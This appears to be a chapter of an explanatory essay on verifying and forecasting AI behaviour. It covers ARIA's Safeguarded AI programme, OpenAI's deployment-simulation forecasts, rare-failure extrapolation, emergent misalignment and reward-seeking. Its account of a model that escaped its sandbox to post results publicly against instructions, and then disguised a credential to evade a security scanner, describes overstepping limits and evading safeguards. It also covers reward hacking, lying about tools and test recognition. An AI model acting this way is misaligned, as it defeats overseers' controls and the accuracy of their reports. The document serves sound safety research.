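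This idea could be dangerous as well as infeasible. A regulator who took the one-in-a-million certificate at face value might remove the monitors and unknowingly accept a 1% risk. A law that let chips run only approved programs would also give enormous power to whoever wrote the specifications, and a government could use the law to ban software that its critics relied on. These dangers are reasons to publish the assumptions with every certificate and to limit who controls the approvals, rather than reasons to avoid proofs.

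### ARIA's change of course

The main public programme to develop these ideas is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the framework paper, and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

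In November 2025, the programme dropped the part of its plan that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary commercial development would probably soon supply many of the abilities he needed. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the process immediately, and they agreed to end it.

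In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the programme director, set out the revised plan in a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She explains that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the tools themselves, including languages for describing uncertain systems, a database designed for AI agents that write proofs, and ways for people to review the results. Her second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now puts more emphasis on making society resilient to AI.

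ARIA is starting with cybersecurity. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once ran over dedicated wires but now use the internet. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. It built systems with formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people on board. Human experts did most of the work on such projects, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA hopes that AI will greatly reduce this work.

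The new plan is more realistic than the old one. A firewall has a fairly clear specification, and it can protect a water company from an attacking AI, whoever built that AI. But it doesn't help anyone predict what the AI will do elsewhere. Having less hope for gatekeepers also means having less hope that the most powerful systems will act only through verified channels. The thesis is still a plan without results, and Ammann lists as an open question whether people should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

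### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon be able to find the proofs their plan needed. The best system they mentioned could prove 82.6% of a collection of known theorems. They were right about finding proofs, since by late 2026 AI was producing machine-checked proofs of major new results, such as OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Fortnow described in October. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he thought the greatest difficulties lay in modelling and specification.

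Suppose a verified controller takes 80 units of work for the proof, 10 for the specification and 10 for the world model. If AI cuts the proof work by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 20.8, which could make verification worthwhile for many programs that nobody would have verified before. But the specification and the world model now account for 96% of the remaining work, so a second hundredfold improvement in proof-finding would save less than one unit.

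AI can also find certificates that people would struggle to write. One kind is a Lyapunov function, a number that is calculated from a system's state and keeps falling as the system settles down. For the controller that revised its target by the rule 0.8x + 4, the distance from 20 is such a number, because it shrinks by a fifth at every step. For an electrical grid controlled by a neural network, people may be unable to write down a suitable function. An AI could search for one, and a small trusted program could then check that it works.

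But a stronger prover doesn't correct a bad specification. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of patients by age, but specifies only that the ages in the output must never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and this is trivial to prove. The specification must also require that the output contain the same patients as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but gaps in a specification for a hospital or a grid could be much less obvious. An AI that searches for any program with a valid proof may be very good at finding such gaps. It could exploit a false assumption in the world model in the same way.

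Ammann recognises that as proofs become more automatic, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show reviewers unusual cases and counterexamples. In the sorting example, an AI could ask whether the programmer meant to allow an empty list. *In response to critiques* proposes that AI also help experts write world models, but advises against fully automating the task, because the AI's mistakes or hidden aims could end up in the model.

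Such help could make both tasks much easier, but neither has a simple checker comparable to MetaMath's 300-line program. A computer can check whether a proof follows from its assumptions without any data about the world, but someone has to measure a grid to find out whether the assumptions about it are true. Evidence about a storm that comes once in 50 years takes a long time to collect. People also have to judge for themselves whether a specification captures what they want.

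### Safe but useless

A car that never leaves the garage meets the specification that it must never hit an obstacle. To show that a system does some good, the designer also needs to specify what it should achieve. *In response to critiques* describes how a verifier could treat the two specifications together as a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the system must reach a goal while avoiding forbidden states. For example, the car might have to reach its destination within an hour without hitting anything.

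Over-approximation makes the second half of that problem harder. A model that exaggerates the dangers can still be used to prove that the car won't crash. But if the model also allows every possible traffic jam, nobody can prove that the car will arrive on time, because the road might stay closed all day. The designer could estimate from last year's traffic that the car will arrive on time on 95% of days. This statistical forecast would be useful, but it could fail if traffic patterns changed. A system may therefore come with a proof of safety and much weaker evidence of benefit.

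The choice of baseline can blur the difference between the two. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose a grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout tomorrow if its operators carry on as usual, and a 1 in 2,000 chance with an AI in control. If "doing nothing" means leaving the operators in charge, the AI meets the specification and is an improvement. But if it means that nobody runs the grid, a blackout is almost certain, and an AI that causes one every other day would also meet the specification.

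Somebody also has to decide whose harm the specification covers. ARIA funds research on how groups of people could deliberate about acceptable risks, to produce specifications that the affected public would endorse on reflection. Animals can't take part in these discussions. A verified controller for an egg farm could meet every limit on cost, fire and food safety while crowding the hens as tightly as before. A minimum floor area per hen would be easy to specify and check, but the verifier will enforce it only if somebody includes it in the specification.

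## Forecasting how trained models will behave

Nobody has written a world model or a complete specification for a general chatbot, so a verifier would have nothing to check its replies against. Its developer can still predict how often the chatbot will behave in certain ways, then count how often it does. This is close to the statistical prediction Goertzel asked for in 2010. Such forecasts don't require a theory of the model's goals, and there is now a record of how well they work.

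Most of that record concerns models that already exist, because a developer can run a finished model and observe its behavior. It is much harder to predict what a training procedure will produce before running it.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

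1. Pick recent conversations with the current model at random. Cut each one off just after a message from the user, which removes the old reply and everything that followed.
2. Have the new model write the missing reply.
3. Run an automated auditor over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model, the grader, count the replies that contain each kind of misbehaviour. The share is the forecast.
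5. After the release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

Suppose the grader finds that the new model falsely claims to be working in the background in 30 of 200,000 replies. The forecast is then 15 cases per 100,000 replies. If the actual rate is 30 or 7.5 per 100,000, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attachments. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were unsafe content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts.

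The forecasters registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale between forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

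The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. One of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses prompts that earlier models failed on, predicted 7 correctly. In three of its six misses, the test showed no change because none of the models failed its extremism prompts.

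The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

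In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for this was 21 times too low, but the forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple was correct.

### The forecast that nothing will change

A far cheaper method is to assume that the new model will behave like the old one. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a forecast that simply repeated GPT-5.2's rates, and the simulation didn't win. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The score for each category was

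−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of cases among N real replies. Lower is better. This score gives most weight to common faults, and three categories almost decided the result. The simulation lost heavily on made-up facts and calculator hacking, and won heavily on lying about tools. The forecasts from before the release did no better against this baseline.

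The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive because the actual rates for GPT-5.4 run from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000, so anyone who knows which faults are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the old rates. Both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5, but the largest error is a factor of about 21 for the simulation and about 5 for repeating the old rates.

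The simulation is most useful for categories whose rates change. Its predictions were closer to the actual rates than the old rates were in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is an advantage because developers mostly want to know about the changes. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change, and a large predicted change could be due to a fault in the simulation.

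To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because these contained the right user messages, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and with a perfect one, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't control what users will ask.

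The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that model's release. But this is only one success, on a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about. Automated auditing has also failed. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which automated auditors largely failed on models deliberately hardened against them. When Rosu and Wang trained their own auditor, their first reward schemes taught it to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established.

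### Tests that models recognise

Replaying real conversations helps reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. GPT-5.2's written reasoning also mentioned how people might check its work in 76% of one group of tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

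A replayed conversation looks real to GPT-5.2, but a more capable model might notice clues that GPT-5.2 misses, so developers would have to repeat this check for each new model. Developers also rely on a model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. If future models stop writing down their intentions, the grader will undercount these kinds of deception both before and after release, and the forecasts could look accurate even though they miss the same cases.

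Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other programs. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 work sessions in which its staff had used a coding agent. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services.

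### Forecasts by outsiders

Only the developer has the private conversations, so outsiders need a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote.

Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 3 on average for the three most recent models. Across all five, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. This is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two or three years old and many were very short. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely related to agents, such as misreporting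 finished work, than for the rest.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in an earlier ranking based on Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, the order was almost the same. The judge was an OpenAI model, and they admit that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Changing the judge made little difference, but the second judge was also from OpenAI.

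Agreement between the two rankings is weaker evidence about serious dangers than it appears. Petri tests for high-stakes behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely measure common faults, such as made-up facts. If so, an outsider could rank the models correctly on everyday quality and still learn little about which is most likely to do something disastrous.

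### Faults too rare to see

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, simulating a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Some requests have a much higher elicitation probability than others, and the highest in a large collection of requests will usually be higher than the highest in a small one.

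Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

where c and b are constants that the forecaster estimates from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the highest flood in a century.

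Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. According to the formula, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. A developer who has not seen a single harmful answer can therefore forecast that the worst request in 10,000 will have a chance of 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 2%.

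To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the right answer. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error on a log scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250. Underestimating the danger is the worse mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

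Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

They also tried to forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The model answered multiple-choice questions under different instructions about its job and personality. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad answer were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average. But quiz answers may be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

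The method improves on counting failures, but it predicts only what happens when people send more requests of the same kind. Jones and colleagues didn't test it on changes in what people ask. Somebody trying to misuse a model will learn from each refusal, so the worst request in real use may come from outside the collection.

### The model that kept trying

A new ability can produce behaviour that earlier tests weren't designed to catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

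In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its results.

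The harm was minor, but OpenAI couldn't take back what the model had published. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces that the program joined when it ran. It openly explained that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

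Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and turned the incidents into new tests. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the remaining cases to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

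This is a good example of learning from a limited release, and of how a forecast can fail even when its statistics are correct. Studying models that stopped at obstacles could not have revealed how often this model would escape from its sandbox. The new tests cover the failures that OpenAI has seen, but the next ability may bring different ones.

Such failures aren't confined to one model. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) attributes some real-world incidents to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. It cites a technical report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

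### Bad lessons from narrow training

A developer would learn much more by predicting such behaviour before paying for training. The predictions can be badly wrong if the developer uses the obvious method, which is to look at the training examples and assume that the model will learn to do what they show.

For *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans, neither of which appeared in the examples. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned. This effect, now known as emergent misalignment, surprised the researchers.

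In a second experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader misbehaviour didn't appear. The code was the same, but writing it no longer implied that the assistant wanted to harm anyone. This suggests that a forecaster should consider what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions as well as what it does in them.

Developers can use that idea to change the outcome. In "inoculation prompting", they tell the model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable, so that it can cheat without learning that it is an assistant that disobeys. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) says that this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour that training on reward hacking can cause, but that the model may still generalise in undesirable ways. The idea therefore helps predict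 the direction of the effect better than its size.

Training a model to behave well in some ways can also improve its behaviour in others. In 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the model improved on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. It improved in subjects that the training hadn't covered, and resisted prompts meant to give it a bad character. The same method had much weaker effects on the other models they tried. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Either way, a developer couldn't have relied on the result from one model to predict the result for another.

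### Working for the grader

Reinforcement learning creates another problem for forecasters, because a model can learn to pursue a high score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A simple program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of reward. A model might also be reward-seeking without reward hacking. For example, it might avoid cheating on a coding task because the grader would probably notice, but it may cheat when it predicts that nobody will check.

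Tests can't distinguish that model from an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, claiming that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while its leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents claiming that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

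In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool. It then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
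|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the other when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A forecast based only on the 9% would have been badly wrong once the model's beliefs changed. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

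The researchers also used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, to measure whose preferences a model followed. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. On average over 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between the other three changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

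The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers think they trained that model less successfully than the others. They also found that some models treated the set-up as a test and chose what users preferred because the models expected graders to reward that choice.

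It isn't clear how general the effect is. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, gave 15 points, up from 2. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. More reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make every model a reward-seeker, so a forecaster needs to know which features of the training matter.

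### Why some habits spread

The variety of training tasks may influence which habits a model learns. Suppose training lasts for 1,000 steps and multiplies a habit's strength by 1.01 each time the habit is rewarded. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets stronger only when the model practises that task, while the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward gets stronger on every task. Suppose also that the general strategy starts at a thousandth of the strength of each trick.

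With only one kind of task, the trick and the general strategy grow at the same rate, so the general strategy stays a thousand times weaker. With ten kinds of task, the model practises each one for 100 steps, which makes that task's trick 2.7 times stronger. The general strategy grows during all 1,000 steps and becomes about 21,000 times stronger, so it ends up nearly eight times as strong as any trick.

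Real training is far more complicated, but *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a more careful toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over. When both quantities are plotted on log scales, the boundary between runs where it takes over and runs where it doesn't is nearly a straight line. If something similar holds for real models, developers could estimate whether reward-seeking will take over in a planned training run. It would also be a problem for anyone building a general system, because developers make models general by varying their training.

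How a model behaves after reinforcement learning also depends on its dispositions beforehand. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes how a habit that is already common gets more chances to earn rewards, and so becomes more common still. Two models could therefore go through the same reinforcement learning and end up with different characters, so a forecaster has to measure a model's dispositions before this stage begins.

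*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have checked it on several training set-ups and models. They want to replace arguments about which pressures matter with measurements, so that developers can change whatever is making a bad trait spread.

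Predicting that a trait will spread is harder than explaining afterwards why it did, but a developer who measured these pressures early in a training run could forecast how the rest would go and stop if the forecast was bad. There is some evidence that other aspects of training are regular enough to forecast. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* describes a method that extrapolates a model's final parameter changes from an early part of its training. The regularity behind the method held in experiments with 13 models and 10 training algorithms, and the method made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of reasoning performance. But a model's honesty may change less smoothly than its reasoning scores, especially if the model suddenly finds a new way to cheat.

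### Counting misbehaviour and measuring benefit

Nearly all these forecasts are about rates of bad behaviour. In a rate, an invented film title and an invented drug dose each count as one made-up fact, although only the second could kill someone. A forecaster who wanted to predict harm would have to estimate how bad each case is and what the user does next. Predicting net benefit would also require knowing how much the model helped everyone else. The grader can't see much of this because it happens after the conversation ends, when the user sees a doctor or runs the code.

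None of the 20 categories in OpenAI's study concerns animals, although OpenAI says the method could predict any property of a model in use. A developer could reuse the marking scheme from an animal-welfare test to forecast how often a new model will give farmers advice that ignores their animals' suffering. But the manager of the egg farms might ask for advice only once. That reply would count as one case in 100,000, as would a careless remark about a goldfish, even though the reply could affect 100 million hens.

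New uses are a further problem. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method will work when a model gains substantially new abilities. The developer replays conversations that people have already had, but if a new model can run a company, there may be no earlier conversations with an AI about running one. The developer will then have to invent them, and the test will have all the problems of any made-up test.
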